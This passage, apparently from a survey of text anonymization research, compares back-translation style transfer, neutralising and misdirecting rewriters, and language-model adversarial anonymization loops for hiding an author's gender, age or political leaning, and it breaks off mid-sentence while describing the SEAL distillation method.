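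Rabinovich and colleagues wanted to prevent this loss because they thought a good translation should still sound like its author. They built translators with separate components for men and women, which raised accuracy by 3.8 points from French into English and by 7.0 from German. In one man's speech, for instance, the ordinary system translated *vraiment* as *really*, while the male version used *exactly*, which is more typical of men in English. A translator that can restore signs of an author's gender could presumably also add signs of the wrong one.

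### Into French and out again

Prabhumoye and colleagues first trained two standard neural translation models, one from English to French and one from French to English, on about 5.4 million sentence pairs from parliamentary proceedings, news commentary and web pages. The training data did not include the political comments.

One of the comments was "i thank you, rep. visclosky." Pete Visclosky was a Democratic congressman from Indiana. The first translator turns the comment into "je vous remercie, rep. visclosky." The second translator's encoder converts the French into lists of numbers, called the *content code* z. This encoder stays fixed from then on, so it can't adapt during training to pass along more of the original style. The same encoder is used for both parties and every other task.

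Two new decoders, one for each party, write English from the code. The Democratic decoder trains on comments from Democratic politicians' pages. For each comment, it receives the code of the French version and must write the original English. Translation thus at least partly makes up for the missing paired data, because it supplies a version of each comment that should have less style. The decoder learns to put the style back. To change a comment's slant, the system sends the comment's code to the other party's decoder.

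Each decoder minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_recon + 15 × L_class

L_recon = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

L_class = −log q(target party | x̂)

Here xₜ is the t-th word of the original comment, x̂ is the decoder's output, and q is the probability that a party classifier gives. The first loss falls as the decoder recovers the original wording, and the second falls as its output sounds more like the target party. The weight of 15 on the classifier loss is less extreme than it looks, because the reconstruction loss has a term for every word and the comments averaged 16 words, while the classifier loss has only one term per sentence.

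The Republican decoder turned the thank-you to Visclosky into "i'm praying for you sir." The Democratic decoder had no slant to change, but it wrote "i thank you, senator visclosky", although Visclosky was a member of the House.

The French sentence in this example still contains the congressman's name and still thanks him. Translation can standardize spelling and slang. In *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation* (2021), translating "thank u papi" into German and back produces "Thank you daddy", which loses the word that suggests a Latino author. But translation keeps names and topics, which are common in political comments, so most of the change in slant has to come from the decoders and the classifier.

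### A classifier that has stopped learning

The party classifier is a convolutional network that looks for patterns in a sentence five words at a time. Prabhumoye and colleagues also gave it two extra inputs per word, which record whether the word is on a list of words that one party's commenters use unusually often. They trained it on 80,000 comments that were not used to train the decoders, and it labelled 92% of real comments correctly. The gender classifier labelled 82% of Yelp sentences correctly.

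After that the classifier doesn't change, whereas in A4NT the classifier and the rewriter train in alternation. A fixed classifier is simpler to train with. It can also accept the blends of words that made training fail in the captioning experiments before A4NT, because it was never trained to tell machine output from human writing and so hasn't learned to penalise blends. Prabhumoye and colleagues still move the blends closer to single words as training goes on.

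The disadvantage, which alternating training avoids, is that a word such as *praying* keeps raising the Republican score no matter how often the decoder uses it. The reconstruction loss limits this somewhat because it trains the decoder to reproduce comments that people wrote.

### The comparison with a cross-aligned autoencoder

For comparison, Prabhumoye and colleagues retrained the system from *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017). It is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns by reproducing its input. It encodes a sentence as a content code and decodes that code with a style label, so switching the label should switch the style. Two discriminators, one for each style, train alongside it. Each compares real sentences in its style with sentences converted into that style, and the autoencoder trains to make the two sets indistinguishable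 as populations. The discriminators take the decoder's internal states as input instead of its words, because the states vary smoothly and gradients can pass through them.

The method depends on Shen and colleagues' strong assumption that both collections have the same distribution of content and differ only in style. They also argue that it works best when content accounts for most of the variety in the text and style has fairly simple effects. Comments to politicians probably violate the assumption about content. If one party's pages attract more prayers and the other's more pleas for gun control, matching the two collections means changing what people wrote about.

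*Transfer accuracy* is the share of rewritten sentences that the classifier assigns to the target group.

| Task | Cross-aligned autoencoder | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Slant, both directions | 75.82% | 88.01% |
| Republican to Democratic | 65.44% | 80.55% |
| Democratic to Republican | 86.20% | 95.47% |
| Gender, both directions | 60.40% | 57.04% |
| Male to female | 64.75% | 54.59% |
| Female to male | 56.05% | 59.49% |

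Back-translation scores 12 points higher than the autoencoder on slant and 3 points lower on gender. The slant lead is less impressive than it looks, because the same classifier guided the back-translation decoders in training and scored the output. The autoencoder was trained against its own discriminators instead. Prabhumoye and colleagues also don't report results without the classifier's loss, so it is hard to tell how much translating through French contributed. A plain autoencoder without translation scored 61% when rewriting towards Democratic and 64% towards Republican.

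Both main systems were much better at making a comment Republican than at making it Democratic. Perhaps the classifier tends to label vague or garbled comments Republican, which would raise any system's score in that direction. But the plain autoencoder's gap between the two directions was only three points, which suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

The gender result also shows that transfer accuracy is a poor measure of hiding. With a transfer accuracy of 57%, the system mostly failed to imitate the other gender, yet the classifier identified the true gender only 43% of the time, which is close to guessing. For slant, the classifier identified the original party only 12% of the time, so an attacker could usually recover it by reversing the classifier's guesses, as with A4NT's results for age.

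### Whose politics do the labels record?

Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues collected the comments for *RtGender* to study how people respond to men and women in public life. The political part has 13.9 million comments from the Facebook pages of 412 members of Congress, keeping only direct replies to the politician's posts. Each comment is labeled with the politician's party, not the commenter's. To protect the commenters, the researchers kept only first names and replaced user IDs with random numbers.

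Prabhumoye and colleagues treat the label as the commenter's own leaning. Many people who write on a politician's page are presumably supporters, so the label will often be right, but the dataset has no record of commenters' views to check it against. A Democrat who scolds a Republican senator counts as a Republican. The 88.01% figure means that the classifier usually assigned rewritten comments to the other party's pages. This experiment can't show whether the commenters' own politics became harder to infer.

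The system's own output shows the difference.

| Direction | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic to Republican | "as a hoosier, i thank you, rep. visclosky." | "as a hoosier, i'm praying for you sir." |
| Democratic to Republican | "thank you for all you are doing for us, attorney general harris!" | "thanks lawmaker for all you do for us, senator scott!" |
| Republican to Democratic | "i will continue praying for you and the decisions made by our government!" | "i will continue to fight for you and the rest of our democracy!" |
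| Republican to Democratic | "tom, i wish u would bring change." | "brian, i am proud to have you representing me." |

In the second row, the decoder replaced the person being thanked. This edit works very well for a label that records whose page a comment appeared on, but the commenter would be thanking the wrong politician. In the last row, the decoder turned a complaint into praise. The first and third rows are closer to what Prabhumoye and colleagues wanted, though a prayer could be part of the message or only its style, depending on how meaning is defined.

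*Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018), which used the same source of comments, confirms that names are a problem. Names such as Donald Trump's indicate slant, so the classifier leads the rewriter to swap them for names from the other side. Shetty and colleagues had replaced names with neutral labels in the political speeches they used, and doing the same here would have made the test more informative.

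Filtering the data also affects the result. Prabhumoye and colleagues removed gender-neutral sentences such as "thank you" from the Yelp reviews, along with any sentence whose estimated probability of coming from one gender was below 0.7. They filtered the political comments in a similar way. They applied these filters before dividing the data, so the test sentences also have strong markers.

This probably explains part of the classifiers' high accuracy. On unfiltered blog sentences, Shetty and colleagues' gender classifier was about as accurate as chance. The filter makes rewriting harder in one respect, since every sentence contains something that needs hiding. But most of what people write is closer to "thank you", and the experiment doesn't show whether the system would leave such sentences alone or rewrite them unnecessarily. The filter also removes many of the people Bamman and colleagues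 described, who don't write like their group.

### More languages and higher scores

Later the same year, Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Multilingual and Feedback-Based Back-Translation*, made two additions. First, they translated each sentence into both French and German and averaged the two codes:

z = (z_French + z_German) / 2

The quirks of any one translation should then matter less. Second, they added a *feedback loss*. The system rewrites a Democratic comment as Republican and then back as Democratic, and the loss compares the result with the original. A4NT's reconstruction loss has the same purpose, but A4NT never generates the return sentence.

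| System | Slant | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 88.01% | 57.04% |
| French and German | 95.61% | 58.84% |
| French and German, with feedback loss | 97.69% | 64.07% |

The slant scores are suspiciously high. The classifier labels only 92% of real comments correctly, so a perfect imitation of each party should score about 92% on average. The rewritten comments score 97.69%, which means they look more typical of their new party than real comments do. The decoders have probably learned to exaggerate the features that the classifier responds to, as one would expect from training against a fixed classifier. Crowd workers thought the French-only version kept the meaning of the political comments better.

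Neither study had human readers rate slant by itself. According to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of the field, the follow-up left this out because people's own worldviews can bias their judgments of slant. That worry is reasonable, but without human ratings, the classifier is the main evidence that the slant changed.

Other systems used the same data and labels. *Structured Content Preservation* reports higher transfer accuracy than back-translation and more overlap with the original text. *Politeness Transfer* (2020) presents a more restrained method. It replaces the words most typical of one style with a placeholder, and a second network fills the gaps in the other style. *How to keep text private?* (2022), a review of privacy methods, describes another back-translation system, designed to confuse classifiers of gender, race and political leaning at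 the same time.

### Language models and political writing

A language model can rewrite a political text without a separate decoder for each party. Recent research has mostly examined what happens to political leaning when people use these models for other purposes.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish speeches by 710 members of Congress, with neutral instructions such as to improve the grammar or rephrase the text. The party label is the speaker's own, which avoids the main weakness of the Facebook data. Classifiers trained on the original speeches identified the party with a mean F1 of 0.664, which fell to 0.591 on the polished versions. A random baseline scored 0.490, so polishing removed about two-fifths of the classifiers' advantage over chance.

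The classifiers labelled polished speeches Democratic more often, even when the speaker was a Republican, so ordinary polishing would give a Republican some cover but might give a Democrat none. The classifiers had not been trained on polished text, and an attacker who trained on it might recover some of the lost accuracy. The exact figures may not carry over to present-day writing, because the speeches span more than a century, during which the parties' language changed a great deal, and the models are now old.

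Using a model to help compose a political comment may have the opposite effect. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After the release of ChatGPT, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The average shift would move a median user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. The comments also became less toxic.

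Wang and colleagues trace the shift to comments that were probably written with a model's help, which tended to echo the post they answered. The cause is less certain than the trend, because the study is observational and they had to estimate which comments a model had helped write from signs such as length and predictability. Still, the study suggests that a calmer tone doesn't mean the author's leaning is hidden. The two studies are compatible, because polishing a finished speech leaves its position in place, while a model that drafts a reply can add political content.

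Readers may also respond to tone differently from a classifier. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, used a language model to rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet. They wanted to make conservatives more receptive to the headlines, not to hide who wrote them. Replacing emotive words with milder synonyms had no effect on conservatives' trust, but when the model reframed the issue, conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and were more willing to engage with them. The study did not test whether readers judge an author's politics in a similar way. If they do, hiding a leaning from people would require changing an argument's framing as well as its vocabulary.

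Feroz and Kunst also had six language models simulate conservative readers. The simulated readers responded clearly to the milder synonyms, but real readers had not, so a rewriter that passes a test with simulated readers may still fail with real ones.

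## Should the rewriting imitate another group, remove the markers or plant false ones?

A4NT and the back-translation system hide an attribute by *imitation*, rewriting a text until a classifier assigns it to the other group. A rewriter can also aim for *neutralisation*, which leaves the classifier no more accurate than chance, or for *misdirection*, which plants clues to a particular false value that the author chooses or the program draws at random.

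Suppose a 45-year-old writes "first time in a cinema since i left school in 98." These invented rewrites each hide the author's age in one of the three ways.

| Target | Desired result | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The classifier names the other group, here teenagers | "omg first time in a cinema in like forever" |
| Neutralisation | The classifier does no better than chance | "first time in a cinema in years" |
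| Misdirection | The attacker infers a chosen false age, here 25 | "first time in a cinema since i left school in 2019" |

When an attribute has only two values, imitation and misdirection have the same goal, because the only false value is the other group. But imitation systems learn a group's writing habits from its texts, while the misdirection systems described below use a language model that can also change stated facts.

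### Reversing the guess

If a tool rewrites every text to imitate the opposite group, and a classifier is then wrong about 90% of the rewritten texts, an attacker who knows about the tool can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time.

Information theory gives the size of the leak. Treat the classifier as a *binary channel*: the author's true group goes in, a guess comes out, and the guess is wrong with probability e for both groups. If the groups are equally large, the guess reveals this much about the true group:

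I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For e = 0.1, the two products are −0.332 and −0.137, so the guess reveals 0.53 bits. For e = 0.9, the two products swap, so their sum and the 0.53 bits stay the same.

| Attacker's error rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits revealed | 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1 |

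An F1 score below chance, which A4NT reached for age, is a poor criterion of success. Pushing the score below chance gives information back to anyone who reverses the classifier's guesses.

The same arithmetic shows how much the back-translation system hid from its classifiers. If both directions were equally common and equally error-prone, the party classifier's guesses revealed about 0.60 bits on real comments and still 0.47 bits on rewritten ones. For gender, the figure fell from 0.32 bits to 0.01. (A different attacker might extract more from the same texts, so these figures are minimums.)

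*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested the reversal on short medical case descriptions. The attribute was the sex of the person described, not of the author, but the logic is the same. One editor blacked out words such as *he* and *wife*. Another, called SWAP, replaced them with the opposite-sex words. Duong and colleagues built SWAP as a counterexample to a privacy score defined in the same paper, which counts a leak only when a text raises the attacker's confidence in the true value.

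SWAP misled the attacker, GPT-4o-mini, about the author's sex in 74% of cases, and by that score it was the most private of the editors compared on the same cases. When GPT-4o-mini was told about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769 on the same texts.

They also used a more robust measure, *AUC*, which is the probability that the attacker rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. At 0.5 the attacker can't tell men from women, so the distance from 0.5 in either direction measures how well the text still separates the sexes.

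| Version of the text | AUC | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers removed, otherwise unedited | 0.888 | 0.388 |
| Sex words swapped | 0.180 | 0.320 |
| Sex words blacked out | 0.739 | 0.239 |
| Neutral words where possible, such as *they* for *he* | 0.719 | 0.219 |

Swapping left most of the separation in place. Neutral wording did better, but the score was still far from 0.5, presumably because some medical details suggest a sex on their own. For a similar reason, *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) penalises its rewriter for any confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong.

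### When the reversal doesn't work

Imitating another group is safest when few people do it and the rewritten texts are hard to spot. An attacker who doesn't know about the tool has no reason to reverse the classifier's answers, and even one who does know may not benefit from reversing them. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of ordinary texts and 10% of rewritten ones, and the attacker can't tell which are which. If 5% of authors use the tool, the classifier is still right 86% of the time overall, while reversing its answers would make the attacker right only 14% of the time. The attacker will therefore trust the classifier, and most of the 5% will stay hidden. If half of all authors use the tool, the classifier's guesses carry no information about anyone. If more than half use it, the attacker does better by reversing the guesses.

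Choosing the target group at random also prevents the reversal. If a coin toss decides which group each text should resemble, about half the authors keep their own group's style, and a guess based on the rewritten text gives no information about the author's true group. The tool could instead rewrite every text in one group's style, which would also work if the imitation were perfect, but authors from other groups would lose their own style.

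### Taking the markers out

Karadzhov and colleagues' averaging system, an early neutraliser, shows how easily a rewriter can overshoot its target. In one test, the system cut the share of very common words such as *the* from 52% of the text to 45%, when the target was 50%. Karadzhov and colleagues fixed this by making the size of each change depend on the remaining distance to the target.

Emmery, Manjavacas and Chrupała (2018), in *Style Obfuscation by Invariance*, argued that imitating another group encourages changes of meaning. Gender classifiers rely heavily on content words, such as *beard* and *boxers* for men or *pedicure* and *hubby* for women. The easiest way to fool one is to swap a few of these words, for example by replacing *wife* with *husband*. The rewritten text is often a stereotype of the other group.

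One proposed method removes the style before the encoded text reaches the decoder. An encoder-decoder learns to copy its input, while a classifier learns to identify the style from the encoder's output. A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the classifier passes this output forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Each training step therefore makes the classifier better at identifying the style and the encoder better at hiding it. Exchanging one style for another would reduce the classifier's accuracy only briefly, because the classifier keeps training on the true labels and would learn the exchange.

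Emmery and colleagues tested this on five English versions of the Bible. The versions represent styles rather than author attributes, but they contain the same verses, which allowed a comparison with an imitation system trained on matched pairs. A classifier guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. BLEU measures overlap with the original wording. Four people also rated 20 verses per system for meaning.

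| System | Classifier accuracy | BLEU | Meaning (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 86.6% | 100 | – |
| Imitation | 8.0% | 34.9 | 1.88 |
| Invariance | 38.3% | 51.9 | 2.12 |
| Invariance with random noise | 24.6% | 30.0 | 1.35 |

The invariance system kept the meaning best, but the classifier was still right nearly twice as often as chance. Adding noise to the encoder's numbers brought accuracy close to chance but garbled the text, with output such as "A man dwelleth without an dry land". Gradient reversal accounts for only part of the drop in the classifier's accuracy, because the decoder in both systems also received a style label. Without the label, accuracy was 70.8%.

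The 8% guessing accuracy on the imitation system's output reveals less with five styles than it would with two, because a wrong guess rules out only one of the five. If the wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other four styles, each guess revealed about 0.08 bits of information, compared with 0.13 for the invariance system.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting*, applied neutralisation to real attributes. They translated English into French and trained the return translator to reproduce the original while minimising a privacy penalty, with a weight α. In one version the penalty came from a classifier behind a gradient reversal layer. The other version compared the return translator with translators trained on one group each:

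R = maxₐ Σᵢ | log P(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log P(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, a) |

Here X is the input, yᵢ is the i-th word of the output and a is a group. Suppose the women's translator gives *yummy* a probability of 0.04 and the men's gives it 0.01. The penalty for that word is smallest at 0.02, which is twice the men's probability and half the women's. The penalty therefore pushes the translator towards words that no group would find unusual.

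The table shows how often a word-counting classifier recognised the attribute. The gender data were Yelp reviews, and the political data were the Facebook comments labelled by the politician's party. The dialect data were tweets in African-American English and what the researchers call Standard American English.

| Version | Gender | Party | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 93.1% | 86.3% |
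| Ordinary back-translation | 72.5% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| Group comparison, α = 100 | 70.7% | 85.1% | 74.1% |
| Gradient reversal, α = 2 | 70.2% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Gradient reversal, α = 5 | 66.8% | 50.0% | 65.8% |

Every output in the party test was empty, so the 50.0% result doesn't show successful neutralisation. Empty text reveals nothing about its author, as Potthast and colleagues' tests already implied, so a target of "chance" doesn't distinguish it from a good rewrite.

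The group-comparison version kept the text readable but barely improved on ordinary back-translation. One of its better edits replaced *yummy* with *delicious*. It also replaced *girlfriend* with *friend*, which is gender-neutral but changes the meaning.

### Averaging the groups or mixing them

Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Style Pooling*, defined the middle ground explicitly. They trained a separate language model on each group's texts and combined the models into a single target for the rewriter. *Intersection* should keep only what the groups share, and *union* should blend in markers from all of them:

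p_intersection(y) = (1/M) Σⱼ pⱼ(y)

p_union(y) ∝ Πₜ minⱼ pⱼ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here pⱼ is the model of group j, M is the number of groups and yₜ is the t-th word of the rewritten sentence y. Intersection averages the models' probabilities for the whole sentence. For each word, union takes the lowest probability any model gives it. A second part of the training keeps the original recoverable from the rewrite.

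To compare intersection and union, they divided Yelp reviews into three artificial groups and misspelled a different set of five common words in each. Intersection restored the normal spelling 99.2% of the time. Union restored it only 45.2% of the time and introduced misspellings in 46.4% of the places where other groups had spelled the words normally. With both methods, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the group was close to chance (33.3%).

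Suppose one of three groups misspells a word, and each group's model gives a probability of 0.03 to its own group's spelling and 0 to the other. Intersection averages these probabilities, which gives 0.02 for the normal spelling and 0.01 for the misspelling, so it works like a majority vote. Union takes the minimum, which is 0 for both spellings, so it scores them equally. This fits the nearly even split.

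With two groups there is no majority. On the blogs that A4NT used, now divided into teenagers and adults, intersection lowered an age classifier's accuracy on single sentences only from 64.7% to 64.2%. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick had to add a penalty for words that the groups use unequally:

s = (highest frequency − lowest frequency) / highest frequency

They subtract γ × s from the word's score before the decoder turns scores into probabilities. With γ = 25, a word that one group uses 10% less often than the other keeps only about 8% of its weight relative to a word both groups use equally often.

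| Blog sentences, two age groups | Classifier accuracy | Guesses made with over 75% confidence | Distinct words per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 14.2% | 3.22 |
| A4NT | 61.3% | 15.7% | 2.28 |
| Union | 64.0% | 14.2% | 2.71 |
| Intersection | 64.2% | 14.0% | 2.50 |
| Intersection, γ = 25 | 60.9% | 4.8% | 1.47 |
| Intersection, γ = 40 | 59.8% | 2.5% | 0.97 |

The penalty made the classifier much less confident but only slightly less accurate. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that the remaining accuracy comes from content, which a change of style would not remove. The penalty also reduced the variety of words in the rewritten text, which at γ = 40 was less than a third of the original's.

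They also worried that any "central" style might be the majority's, so that rewriting would erase the styles of marginalised communities. The vote in the spelling test could have this effect. If two groups share a form and a third doesn't, the vote removes the third group's form, even when nobody would call it a mistake.

### Planting a false value

*IncogniText* takes the opposite approach. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024), in *IncogniText*, reasoned that new clues to a wrong answer would mislead an attacker more reliably than vaguer clues to the right one. Their system has two steps:

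1. A language model reads the text, guesses the attribute and explains its reasoning.
2. If the guess is right, a language model rewrites the text as if someone with a chosen false value had written it. It receives the explanation, so it knows which clues to change, and optionally the true value.

The system repeats these steps until the model's guess is wrong or the system reaches a limit. More than 80% of the test texts needed only one rewrite. If the model already misclassifies the author, the system leaves the text unchanged, which avoids unnecessary changes for people who don't write like their group. But with a weak model, the system may stop too early.

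The main test used 525 synthetic Reddit conversations and eight attributes, including age, gender, income and occupation. With the best rewriting model, the attacker's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 7.2%. On 196 real Reddit texts in which people disclosed something about themselves, it fell from 73.0% to 12.8%.

Frikha and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which mattered. Without a false target, the loop lowered accuracy only to 36.0%. Adding the target lowered it to 9.5%, and also giving the rewriter the true value lowered it to 7.2%. So the planted clues account for most of the advantage over a loop that only removes clues.

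But someone who knows how the tool works could reverse the attacker's gender guesses and usually be right. The program always drew a value different from the true one, which leaves only one option for gender, and the attacker was right at most about 10% of the time, far below chance.

Planting a false value is safer for attributes with more possible values. If k values are equally common and the tool picks evenly among the false ones, a perfectly planted value reveals log₂(k / (k − 1)) bits about the true one. That is 1 bit for two values, 0.58 for three and 0.15 for ten.

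The leak grows as the author keeps posting. Frikha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who sees many rewritten texts by the same person might infer the true value "by its absence". If there are five possible values and each post gets a randomly chosen false one, it takes about eight posts on average for all four false values to appear. Keeping one false value for all of an author's posts would avoid this and make the author sound more consistent.

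Their own proposal is to draw evenly from all the values, including the true one. As Duong and colleagues point out, no known rule can undo a random value. They also suggest *randomised response*, which keeps the true value with a fixed probability and can put a mathematical limit on how much the choice of value reveals. Frikha and colleagues left both for future work. An even draw would protect authors better from someone who knows the tool. It would also make the published results look worse, because an attacker would be right about gender half the time. Neither method protects against true clues that the rewriter fails to remove.

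### False statements and vague ones

The planted clues are often untrue statements about the author. A language model judged the synthetic conversations for readability, meaning and invented content. It gave IncogniText 92.2 out of 100, compared with 98.8 for a version with neither a false target nor early stopping. Frikha and colleagues argue that the author wants these inventions because they fool the attacker.

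In a later paper, *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a larger drawback. They ran IncogniText with a small model, Llama 3 8B, against a much larger attacker, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. On the synthetic conversations, it lowered the attacker's success from 44.4% to 12.3%, more than the other methods that ran entirely on a local model. But only 34.7% of its rewrites were free of invented information, compared with about 95% for the researchers' own method, which removes clues without planting any.

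On real posts about health conditions, their method hid slightly more than IncogniText (attackers succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.8% for IncogniText) and again invented much less. Misdirection may therefore have little advantage when the attribute is a single stated fact that a rewriter can remove. An invented illness could also do harm, for example if other patients rely on the post or reply with advice.

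Xu and colleagues give an example where a vaguer statement would be enough. A software engineer who mentions "18 years of working experience" is probably over 40. Changing this to *more than 10 years* loses some information and only partly hides the age, but the sentence remains true. Misdirection might change it to *3 years*, which would hide the age better but would be a damaging lie in a job application.

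Neutral rewriting also did better than imitation when people compared the two. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick showed crowd workers 188 blog sentences, each rewritten both by A4NT and by intersection without the extra penalty. The workers judged the intersection version closer in meaning to the original for 72% of the sentences and more fluent for 60%. But that version had hardly lowered the age classifier's accuracy, so part of its advantage may come from hiding less.

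For a widely used tool, removing the markers or rewriting toward a randomly chosen group is better, because attackers will learn how the tool works. A false clue can give stronger protection to a single author whom nobody suspects, provided that no reader will rely on it.

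## How do large language models hide an author's attributes?

IncogniText's cycle of guessing and rewriting is a variant of *adversarial anonymization*, which Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*. One language model acts as the attacker and guesses the author's attributes, and another edits the text to prevent those guesses. An attacker also guides the rewriter in A4NT, but here neither model needs training for the task, because the attacker's feedback is an explanation in English instead of a gradient.

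### One text through the loop

Each round has two steps:

1. The *inference model* reads the current text and tries to infer each attribute the author wants to hide. It writes out its reasoning and lists its guesses.
2. The *anonymizer* receives the text and this reasoning. It removes or generalises the passages behind the guesses and leaves the rest alone.

The loop stops when the inference model can no longer infer any of the attributes or after a fixed number of rounds. Neither model sees earlier versions of the text, since a real attacker would have only the latest one.

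Staab and colleagues follow a synthetic comment through three rounds, with GPT-4 in both roles. The comment's author, who is 45 and writing in 2014, teases someone about a '98 graduation and then makes fun of her own high school days in Texas.

| Version | Main changes | GPT-4's three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 43, 44, 45 |
| Round 1 | *'98* removed, *teased bangs* → *big hair*, *Madonna* → *pop icon*, *the late 80s* → *my youth* | 38, 40, 42 |
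| Round 2 | *Spice Girls* → *popular bands*, *big hair* → *a certain style* | 42, 45, 48 |
| Round 3 | *neon windbreakers* → *certain fashion choices*, *shoulder pads* removed | 28, 32, 35 |

The second round removed two more clues, but GPT-4's guesses became more accurate. It relied on the windbreakers and shoulder pads, which it dated to the 1980s and early 1990s. One good clue can be enough for an accurate guess, so an author may get little protection until the last one is gone. By then the comment had lost most of its humour, which depended on the details. It still contained *lol* and *haha*, which GPT-4 treated as possible signs of a younger adult.

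For comparison, Staab and colleagues ran the same comment through Azure, Microsoft's commercial anonymizer. It masked the year, the decade and the names but left the references to teased bangs, windbreakers and shoulder pads. GPT-4's guesses at the author's age were 41, 43 and 45. Its explanation mentioned Madonna, although Azure had replaced her name with asterisks.

### Results on Reddit profiles

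Earlier evaluations of anonymizers often counted how many revealing phrases a program found. Staab and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this measure with the example "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". A program that masks only one of these statements finds half of the revealing phrases, but the other statement still reveals the author's age. They therefore measured whether a strong attacker, again GPT-4, could infer the attributes from the anonymized text.

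They tested 13 language models, mainly on PersonalReddit, the set of Reddit profiles from their earlier study. They excluded the longest profiles, leaving 426 of the 520.

| Version of the profiles | GPT-4's accuracy over eight attributes |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Azure | 66.3% |
| GPT-4 loop, three rounds | 45.3% |
| GPT-4 loop, five rounds | 41.6% |

Staab and colleagues' loop lowered accuracy from 86.7% on the original text to 45.3% after three rounds. They describe the drop as starting from 66.3%, but 66.3% is Azure's figure, and the loop starts from the original text.

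A good part of this comes from the attacker's feedback. When GPT-4 rewrote the profiles repeatedly without seeing the attacker's guesses, five rounds hid less than two rounds of the full loop. After five rounds of each, the difference was about 10 points.

Even perfect anonymization wouldn't reduce the 41.6% accuracy to zero. Sex accounts for 244 of the 863 labels, and random guessing would get about half of those right, which adds about 14 percentage points to the total. For location, the loop removed precise information far better than general information. After three rounds, GPT-4 could identify only 1.3% of cities, compared with 24.6% after anonymization with Azure, but it still got 46.1% of countries right.

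Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, the loop had removed every mention of the author's sex from a comment about lipstick, but GPT-4 still guessed correctly that she was a woman. Staab and colleagues leave open whether such an attribute counts as anonymized. If the aim is to prevent an attacker from learning anything about the attribute from the text, it does not count, because the topic itself hints at the author's sex. Removing the topic would prevent the author from discussing lipstick.

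GPT-4 also graded its own edits in these tests. When other strong models were the attackers, the results were similar for the first four rounds, but in the fifth, GPT-4's grading overstated its success by about 4 points.

### From style to content

Shetty and colleagues' A4NT deals only with style, while Staab and colleagues' loop deals mainly with what the author says. Staab and colleagues considered a comparison with style-changing systems outside the scope of their study because, they argued, inference from style can be brittle and needs specific training data.

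The loop does remove some features of style when the attacker mentions them. In a comment by a South African school principal, GPT-4 recognised *yebo*, a Zulu word for *yes*, and the anonymizer changed it to *indeed*. In one from New Zealand, *mate* became *friend*. But the anonymizer can act only on markers that the attacker explicitly identifies. A classifier that adds up slight differences in the frequency of common words could still find evidence that GPT-4 never mentions. The loop's results therefore don't show that it would defeat a trained classifier like the ones A4NT faced.

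### Why the rewriter should run on the author's own machine

An author who uses GPT-4 to hide an attribute from strangers must first send the unedited text to the company that runs the model. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that prompts, uploaded documents and conversation logs can contain sensitive information even if nobody trains a model on them. Duan and colleagues add that the provider is certain to receive the original text, while a stranger who reads the anonymized version might not guess the attribute correctly.

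A model that runs on the author's own computer avoids this exposure. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, came close to GPT-4, but few people own the hardware to run a model that large. Even a model half its size ran on a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. Duan and colleagues needed only about 4 GB for a compressed 8B model.

Small models are worse at anonymizing text than large ones. When Duan and colleagues ran the loop with Llama 3 8B, the model deleted harmless details along with revealing ones and turned lively stories into bland summaries. The obvious remedy is to train a small model specifically for anonymization.

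Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) did this with SEAL, described in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*. *Distillation* means training a small model on the output of a larger one. They had GPT-4o run the loop on comments by 275 of the 300 made-up people in the SynthPAI collection, so no real person's text went to OpenAI. For each version of a comment, they recorded the text, the attacker's guesses and its confidence in them, and a judge's scores for usefulness.

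Kim and colleagues then trained the small model in two stages. In the first, it learned from these records to rewrite a text, attack it and judge the rewrite. They used a pair of versions as an example of good rewriting only if the later version was more private than the earlier one and at least as useful. A version counted as more private if the attacker inferred fewer attributes from it, or the same number with less confidence.

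The second stage was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on a better rewrite x_w and a worse rewrite x_l of the same text x:

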